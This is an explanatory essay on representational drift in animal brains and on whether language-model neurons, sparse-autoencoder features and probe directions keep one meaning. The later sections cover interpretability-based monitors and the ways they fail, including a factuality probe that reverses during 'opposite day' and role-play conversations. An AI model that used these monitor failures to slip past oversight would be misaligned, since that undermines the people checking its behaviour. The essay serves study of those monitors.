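The strength of the neurons' responses on one day accounted for 94% of the variation in their responses that same day, 52% eight days later and 8% after 32 days. A linear decoder that used the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74% of the odours on the day it was trained but only 33% on day 32, where guessing would give 25%. Decoders trained and tested on the same day worked nearly as well at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. The odours could therefore still be told apart, but the directions in neural activity that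 separated them had changed.

Training a decoder on several earlier days together did not help. If a small group of stable neurons had encoded the identity of each odour, training on several days should have allowed the decoder to find them.

Schoonover and colleagues also measured the angle between an odour's patterns on different days. It grew by about one degree per day, and the curve they fitted levels off at 89.4 degrees, almost a right angle. At that point, the old pattern doesn't help predict the new one.

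In another experiment, five mice received a foot shock together with one of the odours. They still recognised that odour and retreated from it throughout the recordings, but its pattern in the piriform cortex drifted about as fast as the patterns for neutral odours, at 1.2 degrees per day compared with 1.0.

In the primary visual cortex, the amount of drift depends on what the animal sees. Marks and Goard recorded neurons in 12 mice once a week for five to seven weeks, while the mice watched moving stripes and a 30-second film of natural scenes. Responses to the stripes were highly stable. Of the neurons that preferred a particular orientation in the first session, 96% still preferred the same or a neighbouring one four to six weeks later. But individual peaks in the responses to the film appeared and disappeared over the weeks. About 73% of the peaks for stripes kept their strength from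 the first two sessions to the last two, compared with 54% of those for the film.

A fifth of the neurons responded to both, and in these cells too the responses to the film drifted more. A neuron's activity can therefore stay related to one property while losing its relationship to another, so a probe for one concept may keep working much longer than a probe for another in the same cells. The difference in drift was small or absent in three of the 12 mice.

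### What stays the same

In the parietal cortex, many population statistics stayed the same from day to day. The share of neurons with an activity peak in the maze hardly changed, and neither did the accuracy of newly trained decoders. This is a weak kind of stability, since it would also hold if the neurons swapped roles at random.

The arrangement of the patterns relative to each other may also persist. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) describes an algorithm that draws the parietal activity as a map, placing moments with similar activity close together. The algorithm has no information about the maze, yet the map has the maze's T shape. The neurons that make up this T change over the weeks, but the shape remains recognisable.

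The film reviews from the first section show how this can happen. When the positive reviews moved from (2, 1) to (1, 2) and the negative ones from (−2, 1) to (1, −2), the distance between them stayed at 4. The old probe failed, but it would work again if someone first swapped the two numbers in every activation.

Some changes don't need such a repair. Rule and colleagues give the example of a feature encoded in the sum of two neural signals. If the signals change from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the sum is still 4, so a readout of the sum is unaffected. A researcher who records only the first signal will see it fall by two thirds. In a large population of neurons that performs a simple task, most random changes are harmless in this way, but not all are. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, point out that decoders deteriorate over several weeks, so the brain must have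 some way to compensate.

The best-known evidence for stability under changing recordings comes from *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020). Gallego, Perich and colleagues recorded from six monkeys for up to two years as they moved a handle towards targets, measuring about a hundred neurons at a time in areas that control or sense movement. They summarised the activity by a few patterns in which many neurons vary together. They used ten patterns for the primary motor cortex, so each reach becomes a trajectory through a ten-dimensional space.

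To compare two days, they looked for the linear transformation that made the trajectories as similar as possible, just as swapping the two numbers realigned the film reviews. In one monkey's motor cortex, the aligned trajectories from different days were on average 93% as similar as trajectories from the same day. Without alignment, they were 38% as similar. In an area that prepares movements, a decoder trained and tested on the same day picked the correct target 73% of the time in one example. When tested on a different day, it was right 54% of the time with alignment and 23% without. Guessing among the eight targets would be right 12.5% of the time.

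An alignment method that could make any two recordings match would prove nothing, so Gallego and colleagues distorted some of their data non-linearly. The match became much worse. But the method needs new recordings of the same reaches each time to fit a new alignment, and the decoder can stay fixed only because of this refitting.

The experiment also doesn't show that the monkeys' neurons drifted, because the electrodes picked up different neurons over time. Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, using simulated networks that produce a constant output. The aligned trajectories were stable both in networks where each unit kept its activity pattern and in networks where the units drifted.

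To find out which case applies to real brains, researchers recorded individual neurons in six rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The neurons' activity during this movement stayed very similar for weeks, both in the motor cortex and in the striatum, a deeper region that helps control learned movements. The stable trajectories in monkeys may therefore come from neurons whose individual activity is also stable.

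Evidence from the human visual cortex comes closer to showing that responses change over time while the relationships between them stay stable. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) analysed brain scans of people who looked at natural scenes over many months. A model that predicted the responses in one session became less accurate for more distant sessions, but the dissimilarities between the responses to different images did not change.

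The similarities between patterns can change along with the patterns themselves, as they did for odours in the piriform cortex. Schoonover and colleagues deliberately chose very different odours, so their result may not apply to closely related ones. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) describes earlier findings within single regions as consistent with orthogonal transformations, which rotate or reflect all the patterns together and so preserve the distances between them. A newer question is whether the patterns in different regions rotate in step with each other.

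### Why the patterns change

Many neuroscientists first suspected that drift was a measurement error. An electrode may slip and pick up a neighbouring cell, or a researcher may match the wrong cells in two films. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* reports on a meeting of about 100 neuroscientists. Five initially voted that drift was largely an artefact or a product of poor analysis, but none of them held this view by the end.

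The best evidence that drift isn't measurement error comes from comparisons within the same cells. Schoonover and colleagues presented some odours every day and others only every eight days. In the same neurons and the same sessions, the patterns for the daily odours drifted by 0.4 degrees per day and those for the others by 0.9. A slipping electrode would have affected both. The same reasoning applies to the stripes and the film in Marks and Goard's experiment.

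Animals may also change their behaviour in ways that experimenters overlook. The rats in Jensen and colleagues' experiment gradually altered their forelimb movements while still pressing the lever successfully. On days when the movements changed more, the neurons' activity tended to change more, with an average correlation of 0.30 in the striatum and 0.25 in the motor cortex. For simulated neurons with a fixed relationship to movement, the averages were 0.38 and 0.22. Much of the small drift in these areas could therefore reflect changes in the movements while the link between activity and movement stayed the same.

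Something similar could happen in vision. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of the drift to changes in how an observer samples a stimulus. For example, if the eyes gradually come to rest on different parts of a picture, the brain receives different input from the same picture. Marks and Goard tracked the pupils of four mice and found no clear relationship between eye movements and drift. Gaze may therefore contribute to drift, but it doesn't fully explain their results.

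Hunger, arousal and hormones also affect neurons. These internal states usually fluctuate around an average, so their effects should not build up over weeks the way the changes in the piriform cortex did. But they can make short recordings misleading. Jensen and colleagues found that neurons seemed less stable in recordings of only a few days.

Neurons might keep a fixed relationship to something nobody measured, which is even harder to rule out. Their activity would then only appear to drift because researchers had given it the wrong label, like "black" in the Othello network. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey answer that the maze study modelled many aspects of behaviour and still found drift. That makes a stable but mislabelled code less likely, though no experiment can measure everything an animal does.

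If drift is real, continued learning is a plausible cause. Piriform patterns for familiar odours drifted less than those for unfamiliar odours, but only while the daily presentations continued. After these stopped, both drifted at the same rate, about 1.0 degree per day. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex works like a scratch pad, where new experiences keep overwriting old ones.

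Learning doesn't always speed up drift, however. When two of the mice in the maze learned the meaning of new wall patterns, their day-to-day drift was no faster than before. The neurons that responded to the new patterns had often responded to the familiar ones within the previous ten days, so the new information seems to have gone into a group of neurons that was changing anyway.

*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) offers a way to distinguish drift caused by experience from drift caused by chance. If connections between neurons change at random, activity patterns should drift in no particular direction, while experience should push them in a specific one. The study favours a role for experience. It also cites studies of the hippocampus, an area important for memory and navigation, in which experience made patterns less stable. Experience can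 apparently slow drift in one brain area and speed it up in another.

Random change can produce effects that look like learning. *Stability through plasticity* (2025) describes a model in which connections change at random, but only in ways that leave the output the same. The activity patterns for different memories still become less alike, an effect that researchers often attribute to learning. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) mentions other explanations for drift, including a gradual shift towards patterns with fewer active neurons. Drift may well have different causes in different brain areas.

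Whatever causes the drift, other parts of the brain have to adjust when it changes the information they receive. Rule and colleagues propose that connected regions predict each other's activity, and that when activity in one region drifts, the others use the resulting prediction errors to adjust.

A readout can adjust more easily if a few neurons change abruptly than if all of them change slightly. If ten neurons each indicate whether a mouse should turn left or right, and one suddenly switches sides, the other nine still give the correct answer, which the readout can use to relearn the meaning of the tenth. If all ten change a little every day, the readout has no unchanged majority to rely on. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows that a simple adaptive readout can benefit from such jumps. It also shows that drift in the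 parietal and visual cortex does not follow a Gaussian random walk, the standard model of many small random steps.

### Objections to the term

Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey use the term "representational drift" but warn that both words carry assumptions. The term suggests that the brain has an internal map of the world and that this map is changing. But a mouse that has learned to turn right at a signal only needs brain activity that eventually leads to a right turn, and no part of that activity has to represent the signal. The three researchers prefer to describe neural activity as interacting with the world, and to treat the gradual changes as part of a continuously evolving dynamical system.

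They add that physicists distinguish drift, in which a current carries particles in one direction, from diffusion, in which particles spread out at random. Calling the changes "drift" before measuring their form could therefore suggest the wrong cause.

These warnings apply more to the interpretation of the experiments than to their results. A decoder trained on activity from the first week fails in the fifth, whether or not we call that activity a representation. Rule and colleagues use "representation" only for activity that correlates with stimuli, actions or cognitive variables, which leaves open whether the animal uses that activity. The warnings matter more when someone concludes that a memory has moved from one group of neurons to another, because correlations can change without the memory moving.

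In *Wider Than the Sky*, Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich draw a more ambitious conclusion from smell, proposing an alternative to the idea that the brain maps the world. Vision and hearing have orderly maps, where neurons are arranged to match the layout of what they respond to. The piriform cortex, which processes smell, has no apparent map, since fibres from the olfactory bulb spread across it seemingly at random. Barwich and co-authors see its shifting activity patterns as a flexible strategy for an environment full of different molecules, where air currents and humidity keep changing what reaches the nose.

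This may describe the piriform cortex well, but it doesn't show that smell works without lasting patterns. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) found that responses to odours in the bulb were relatively stable over months, in single neurons and in the population. The bulb also sends signals to several regions besides the piriform cortex. Schoonover and colleagues therefore think animals might identify odours elsewhere, which would explain why their mice still avoided the odour that had been paired with a shock.

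Disordered wiring can't fully explain drift, because the visual cortex has an orderly map and its responses to films still drift. But wiring could affect how much a region's responses drift. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* (2026) presents a model in which the main patterns of joint activity stay stable in the olfactory bulb but drift in the piriform cortex, partly because the piriform cortex receives widely scattered input.

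### Which correspondences drift rules out

Drift refutes the general claim that the brain keeps the same activity pattern for the same thing throughout life. In the piriform cortex, the pattern for an odour changes greatly between the first week and the fifth. But the claim may hold for some areas and properties, such as the orientation of stripes in the visual cortex or practised movements in the motor cortex. The Transmitter mentions neurons in monkeys that kept the same responses to faces for up to a year.

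The recordings are weaker evidence that an old pattern comes to stand for something new. An odour decoder has to choose one of its labels even if the current pattern resembles none of those it learned, so its accuracy can fall to near chance even if no odour now produces another's old pattern. Researchers would have to find, for example, that banana now produces the pattern that mint used to produce. In the parietal cortex, the comparable change would be neurons switching from one type of trial to the other, and few did. Most of the evidence so far is for one thing having several patterns in succession.

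Drift experiments also don't show whether an activity pattern stands for the same thing across contexts at any one time. The experimenters kept the odours, films and mazes as constant as they could to isolate the effect of time. Their same-day decoders worked, but mostly on repetitions of the same few situations. The experiments also don't test whether two brains use the same pattern.

A trained artificial network with frozen weights cannot drift in this sense. It produces the same activations for the same text today and a year from now, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. It has no hunger, hormones or ageing cells that could alter its response. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism by which brain activity could drift even if the connections between neurons stayed the same.

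Artificial networks can drift if their training continues. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) compares this drift with recordings from the mouse visual cortex. But as long as a language model's weights stay the same, any change in its activations during a conversation must come from the conversation's text.

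## Do neurons and learned features keep one meaning throughout a text?

A part of a language model could mean one thing early in a text and something else later, even if the model's weights are frozen. Researchers have looked for parts with a constant meaning among neurons, which are the model's individual units, and among learned features, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

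A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts each activation x into a code z, which contains a weight for each direction in the SAE's dictionary D. The weighted sum of these directions, Dz, should be close to x. For the film reviews, the dictionary could contain (1, 0) for "positive", (−1, 0) for "negative" and (0, 1) for "long". The positive review at (2, 1) then has the code (2, 0, 1), and the negative review at (−2, 1) has the code (0, 2, 1).

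An encoder computes the code from the activation. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise the average of this quantity over all positions t:

‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. R is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the code's entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight. With λ = 0.1, the code (2, 0, 1) has a loss of 0.3, because it reconstructs (2, 1) exactly and its entries add up to 3. The code (3, 1, 1) gives the same reconstruction, since the extra "positive" and "negative" cancel out, but its loss is 0.5, so training favours the simpler code.

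An SAE uses the same dictionary and encoder at every position in every text. The encoder receives only the current activation, although the model's attention modules have already added information from earlier words to it.

### What the objective assumes about time

The training objective also contains an assumption about how features behave over the course of a text, as Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time*. They treat training as Bayesian estimation, a search for the codes that are most probable given the activations. By Bayes' rule,

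P(codes | activations) ∝ P(activations | codes) × P(codes)

The most probable codes are also the ones with the smallest value of

−log P(activations | codes) − log P(codes)

If reconstruction errors follow a normal distribution, the first term is the squared error, apart from constants. The second term must then be the sparsity penalty. Since the objective adds up the penalties from all T positions,

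−log P(z₁, …, z_T) = λR(z₁) + … + λR(z_T) + constant

Removing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The codes are independent because their joint probability splits into separate factors, and identically distributed because those factors all have the same formula. Under this prior, a feature for Harry Potter is no more likely to be active at a word if it was active at the previous one. The five-hundredth word should also need about as many features as the fifth.

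The common types of SAE differ in how they keep codes sparse:

| Type | Source of sparsity | Number of active features per position |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalty on the sum of the code's entries | Can vary, with the same expected distribution everywhere |
| JumpReLU | Penalty on the number of active features | Can vary, with the same expected distribution everywhere |
| TopK | Fixed limit | K everywhere |
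| BatchTopK | Fixed average over a batch of positions | Can vary around an average of K |

The derivation is less exact for BatchTopK. If the total number of features used in a batch is fixed, using more at one position leaves fewer for the others, so the positions are not strictly independent. Lubana and colleagues get independence by treating the total as a penalty weighted equally at every position.

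A prior is an expectation that data can override. A ReLU SAE can activate the Harry Potter feature at twenty words in a row if that helps reconstruct the activations, but the repetition does not reduce the sparsity penalty. TopK is stricter because it allows at most K features per activation, however much information the activation contains.

With SAEs, researchers assume that a feature has a constant meaning when they use one name for a dictionary direction at every position. Neither the prior nor the limit implies this. A model of English that drew each word at random from a bag, regardless of its neighbours, would get the statistics of English badly wrong, but it would involve no assumption about whether the word "dog" changes its meaning.

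### How activations change along a text

To test the prior, Lubana and colleagues measured activations in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each position in the text, they compared activations across many texts to estimate how many directions the activations spread over. They scaled every activation to length 1, averaged the squared cosine between pairs, and took the inverse of that average. For example, if activations spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 0.1 and the estimate is 10.

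This estimate of intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. The model therefore seems to use more directions for later words, perhaps because it has more people, places and events to represent.

Activations also overlapped heavily with earlier ones. A combination of the activations at the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. Some of this overlap would occur by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, 500 random directions would account for about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly. The combination is also fitted to an activation that is already known, so the result measures overlap, not how well earlier activations predict the next one.

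These results conflict with the prior, but they are compatible with a fixed correspondence between patterns and concepts. To justify their measure of dimension, Lubana and colleagues themselves model an activation as

xₜ = Vaₜ

where V is a fixed dictionary and only the amounts aₜ change over time. A story that introduces a dragon on its second page then has a larger amount of the "dragon" direction from that point on, while the direction itself keeps its meaning.

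### Why a tight budget splits features

If activations need more directions than an SAE is allowed to use, similar activations can get very different codes. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature per activation, and its dictionary has one direction through (2, 1) and another through (1, 1). An activation at (2, 1.4) is slightly closer in angle to the first direction, and one at (2, 1.5) is slightly closer to the second, so the SAE gives these nearly identical activations codes with no feature in common.

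With a budget of two features, the SAE could describe both activations exactly:

- (2, 1.4) = 0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.8 × (1, 1)
- (2, 1.5) = 0.5 × (2, 1) + 1.0 × (1, 1)

Now the codes change as gradually as the activations do.

Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the same K features are active throughout a small region, the reconstructions can vary in at most K dimensions, so they must miss some of the variation when the activations there vary in more than K. An SAE with low error therefore has to switch between sets of features within such a region. The proof doesn't show how often this happens or whether the sets overlap.

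They suggest that such switching could explain feature splitting, in which an SAE divides what looks like one concept among several features. The weekdays, which some models arrange in a circle, may be an example. An SAE with a small budget could divide the circle into arcs, each with its own feature, even if the network represents it as a single structure.

Feature splitting can make a concept's activity pattern seem to change when it has stayed nearly the same. If one feature for "danger" becomes inactive halfway through a text and another becomes active, the network may have switched to a new pattern, or its activation may have moved slightly across a boundary that the SAE created. To tell which happened, a researcher has to measure how far the original activations moved.

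### Separating the predictable from the new

As an alternative to ordinary SAEs, Lubana and colleagues developed Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation into two parts:

xₜ = Dz(predictable) + Dz(novel)

An attention module computes the predictable code from the codes of earlier activations, using the current activation to select the relevant ones. An SAE then encodes the remainder. The sparsity penalty applies only to this novel part, so the predictable part can stay similar from word to word without adding to the penalty. Both parts use the same fixed dictionary.

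The researchers trained this system and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed the activations about as well as the best SAEs, explaining 73% of the variance on stories, compared with their 72%. They then tested whether its codes captured the structure of longer stretches of text:

- **Stories.** GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with clear breaks between events. The predictable codes were much more alike for words within one event than for words in different events. The SAE codes mostly differed even within an event, and in other stories they tended to group repeated words such as "and", wherever they occurred.
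- **Misleading sentences.** In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, although most readers first take it for a noun. Grouping words by their predictable codes gave the correct reading, while grouping them by SAE codes gave the misleading one.
- **An invented map.** The model read a 500-word random walk among nine words such as "apple" and "car", where only certain words could follow each other. Its predictions came to fit this map, and the predictable codes reproduced the map's layout.
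- **Conversations.** The predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a much smoother path than the SAE codes did.

Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a code that averages information from earlier words will almost inevitably change slowly. The same problem affects another test, which used 50 misleading sentences, each paired with a clear version such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the predictable codes for the subject and the verb was about the same in both versions. Lubana and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the codes represent several possible readings, but codes that carried no information about the ambiguity would give the same result.

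The invented map allowed a stronger test, because the researchers could intervene on the codes. They replaced the final word's predictable code with the code for another word on the map, and checked whether the model now predicted that word's neighbours. It did for four of the nine words, but replacing any other type of code didn't have this effect. The model had connected "apple" with its neighbours on the map, which it could only have learned from that text. So a word's activation can acquire new content within a text, even though the dictionary used to describe it stays the same.

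Lubana and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. It still assumes that the novel codes are independent over time. In Llama, the novel part often dominated during training and made the predictable part useless, until they changed the type of SAE. The method also worked less well in a deep layer of Llama, where the model may be discarding context that it doesn't need for predicting the next word. The experiments support a better description of how features vary over time, but they did not test whether the features change their meaning.

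### Do neurons have one job?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, with unrelated concepts sharing the same neurons. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are more interpretable than they seemed.

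A neuron in one of a language model's perceptrons computes a single number, its firing strength, from an activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by this strength and adds the result to the activation. For example, if the output vector is (0.5, 0) and the firing strength is 4, the neuron adds (2, 0), which moves an activation from (0, 1) to (2, 1). Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. As long as the weights are frozen, the output vector is the same at every position in every text. Whether it also has the same meaning everywhere depends on when the neuron fires and how later layers use what it adds.

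Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a task requires. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and checked whether it gave "have" a higher probability than "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons that contributed most to this preference, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs by setting all the others to their average firing strengths. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 the preference was almost as strong as in the full model.

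However, a circuit can be small even if its neurons don't keep one meaning. Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron at two positions as two separate parts of a circuit, and a circuit can differ from one input to the next. A neuron could help choose a verb in these sentences and do something unrelated in a recipe.

Their experiment on state capitals comes closer to testing meaning. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, found 257 influential neurons, and selected 23 with particularly clear descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. For five of the groups, changing how strongly the neurons fired changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's description. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

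They then multiplied the firing strength of one of the neurons for saying a capital by various amounts on 50 similar questions. On more than half of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore had a consistent effect across many states, but all the questions asked for the same kind of fact.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 as a "working hypothesis". The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative firing separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its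 most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have first detected one thing and later come to detect related things too. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Another neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure therefore depends on how much weak firing one includes and on what counts as one thing.

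Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which a router sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the firings in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a language model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text.

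Comparing against random text makes this a fairly easy test. A description such as "Colorado" can separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also fires for something rare. Tigges and colleagues report a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. They say their results mean only that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions, not "that every neuron means one thing".

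inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. In two models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

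### What fires a neuron and what it adds

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still contribute the same thing to each of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention the name.

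Shone and Dunlap therefore interpreted neurons' output vectors as well as the texts that make neurons fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If each layer decoded activations differently, moving an output would usually have made it meaningless.

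This is the best evidence here that a neuron's output has a stable meaning, but it doesn't rule out exceptions. The effect of a fixed output vector can still depend on its strength and on the context that later layers combine it with. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but together steered the model towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt designed the vectors to do this, so they don't show that ordinary neurons behave the same way. But they show that a direction's meaning in a network can depend on its strength.

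### Features in random networks

Good descriptions of features or neurons can also mislead for a simpler reason. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language.

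For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts showed where the feature was active. Features from the random networks often scored about as well as those from the trained networks, especially in the larger models.

Ordinary random networks may score above chance because the same word always starts from the same list of numbers, so its identity can survive many layers of random processing. In a further control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance. Features from random networks also tended to respond to only one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

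A feature can have an accurate description without representing a concept that the network has learned. For example, a feature that responds to the word "bank" in every text is consistent, but it doesn't separate the word's two meanings.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They report that feature attribution can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs performed about as well on four types of evaluation when some of their own components kept their random starting values throughout training.

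Better scores can catch some of these failures. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) examined SAEs for the image model CLIP. Scores that compared features with concepts labelled by people clearly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations, while a score for whether each feature has a single meaning barely did.

Arora and colleagues' experiment on capitals is less open to this objection, because the model had to answer real questions, which a random network could not have answered correctly, and the intervention changed its answers in the expected way. For descriptions that only predict when a neuron fires, it would be useful to know how many neurons in a random network also appear to have "one main job".

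### One main job and one meaning

A neuron can have one main role without having the same meaning in every context. Its main role is whatever accounts for most of its important firings in the texts researchers examined, so it can also respond rarely or weakly to other things. A fixed correspondence allows no such exceptions within the range of texts it covers.

The difference matters when someone uses a neuron on new texts. If the Colorado neuron fires strongly on 950 passages about Colorado and 50 about tornadoes in a general collection of texts, the label "Colorado" is right for 95% of its strong firings. In a collection of weather reports with the same amount about Colorado but 100 times as much about tornadoes, the neuron would fire strongly on 950 passages about Colorado and 5,000 about tornadoes, and the label would be right only 16% of the time. The neuron would have the same two meanings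 in both collections, but tornadoes would be too rare in the first to affect its label much.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to Goodfire by recalling that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A label that fits nearly all ordinary text may not be enough for that, because unusual situations are where a rare second meaning is most likely to matter.

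Whether a meaning stays constant also depends on whether a label describes what activates the neuron or what the neuron does. "Adds the name John" describes the effect of the layer 28 neuron in both of its known contexts. "Password cracking" describes only one of those contexts, so a hacking monitor that relied on this neuron would also flag text about the Gospels.

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, a concept could still have several patterns. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a single neuron usually didn't make a model get a fact wrong, because several neurons with related meanings contributed to the model's answer. Different texts could activate different neurons in such a group, so a monitor that reads only one neuron could miss the concept in some texts. Shone and Dunlap also used selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searches for keywords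 or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

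## Do concept directions change during a conversation?

Researchers usually compute concept directions from short texts, such as single statements or one-paragraph stories, but people hold long conversations with language models. A direction that works at the start of a conversation might fail halfway through.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. By the end of some conversations, a direction for "factual" scored false answers higher than true ones.

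### Measuring factuality turn by turn

Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to write yes/no questions and removed the ambiguous ones by hand. The true answer to half of them was "yes". Some were generic questions unrelated to the conversation, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective conscious experiences.

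They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. This showed how the model encoded both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell true answers from false ones.

To follow the probe through a conversation, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

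Here φ is the probe's score before the logistic function, a⁺ is the true answer to question q, a⁻ is the false one, and the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose there are two questions. The true and false answers score 3 and −1 on the first question, and 2 and 0 on the second, so the margin is 4 + 2 = 6. If a conversation changes the first pair of scores to −2 and 1 and the second pair stays the same, the margin falls to −3 + 2 = −1.

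A negative margin therefore means that false answers score higher on balance, but not necessarily on every question. The margin also stays the same when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. If the true answer scores −1 and the false one −4, the margin is +3, but a probe with its threshold at zero would label both answers false.

### Opposite day

In the first test, a short scripted exchange, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including the answer that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The announcement alone greatly reduced the margin on generic questions, and after the examples the margin was negative. A direction for "ethical" reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

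Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this first probe had never measured factuality. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so in ordinary conversations the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, but on opposite day the model is supposed to give the false answer.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first tracking whether an answer is true and the second whether it is the expected answer. In ordinary conversations, true answers are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). Training a probe from zero weights gives weights proportional to (1, 2), and weights of (1, 2) give true answers a score of 5 and false ones −5. On opposite day, true answers are at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2), so the same weights give true answers −3 and false ones 3. The probe now scores false answers higher than true ones, although the first number still tracks truth.

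Adding opposite-day examples to the training set fixes the problem. Training on all four points gives weights along (1, 0), which sort every answer correctly. Lampinen and colleagues retrained their probe this way and used it in the rest of their main experiments.

### Consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma. One was a published exchange in which a user discusses consciousness with a language model. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers presented the model's side as Gemma's own.

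The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for generic questions, but it became negative in both cases for questions about the conversation's topic, even with the retrained probe. The original probe gave similar results.

Gemma's own answers changed too. Lampinen and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers, with a dash where they give no figure:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
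|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
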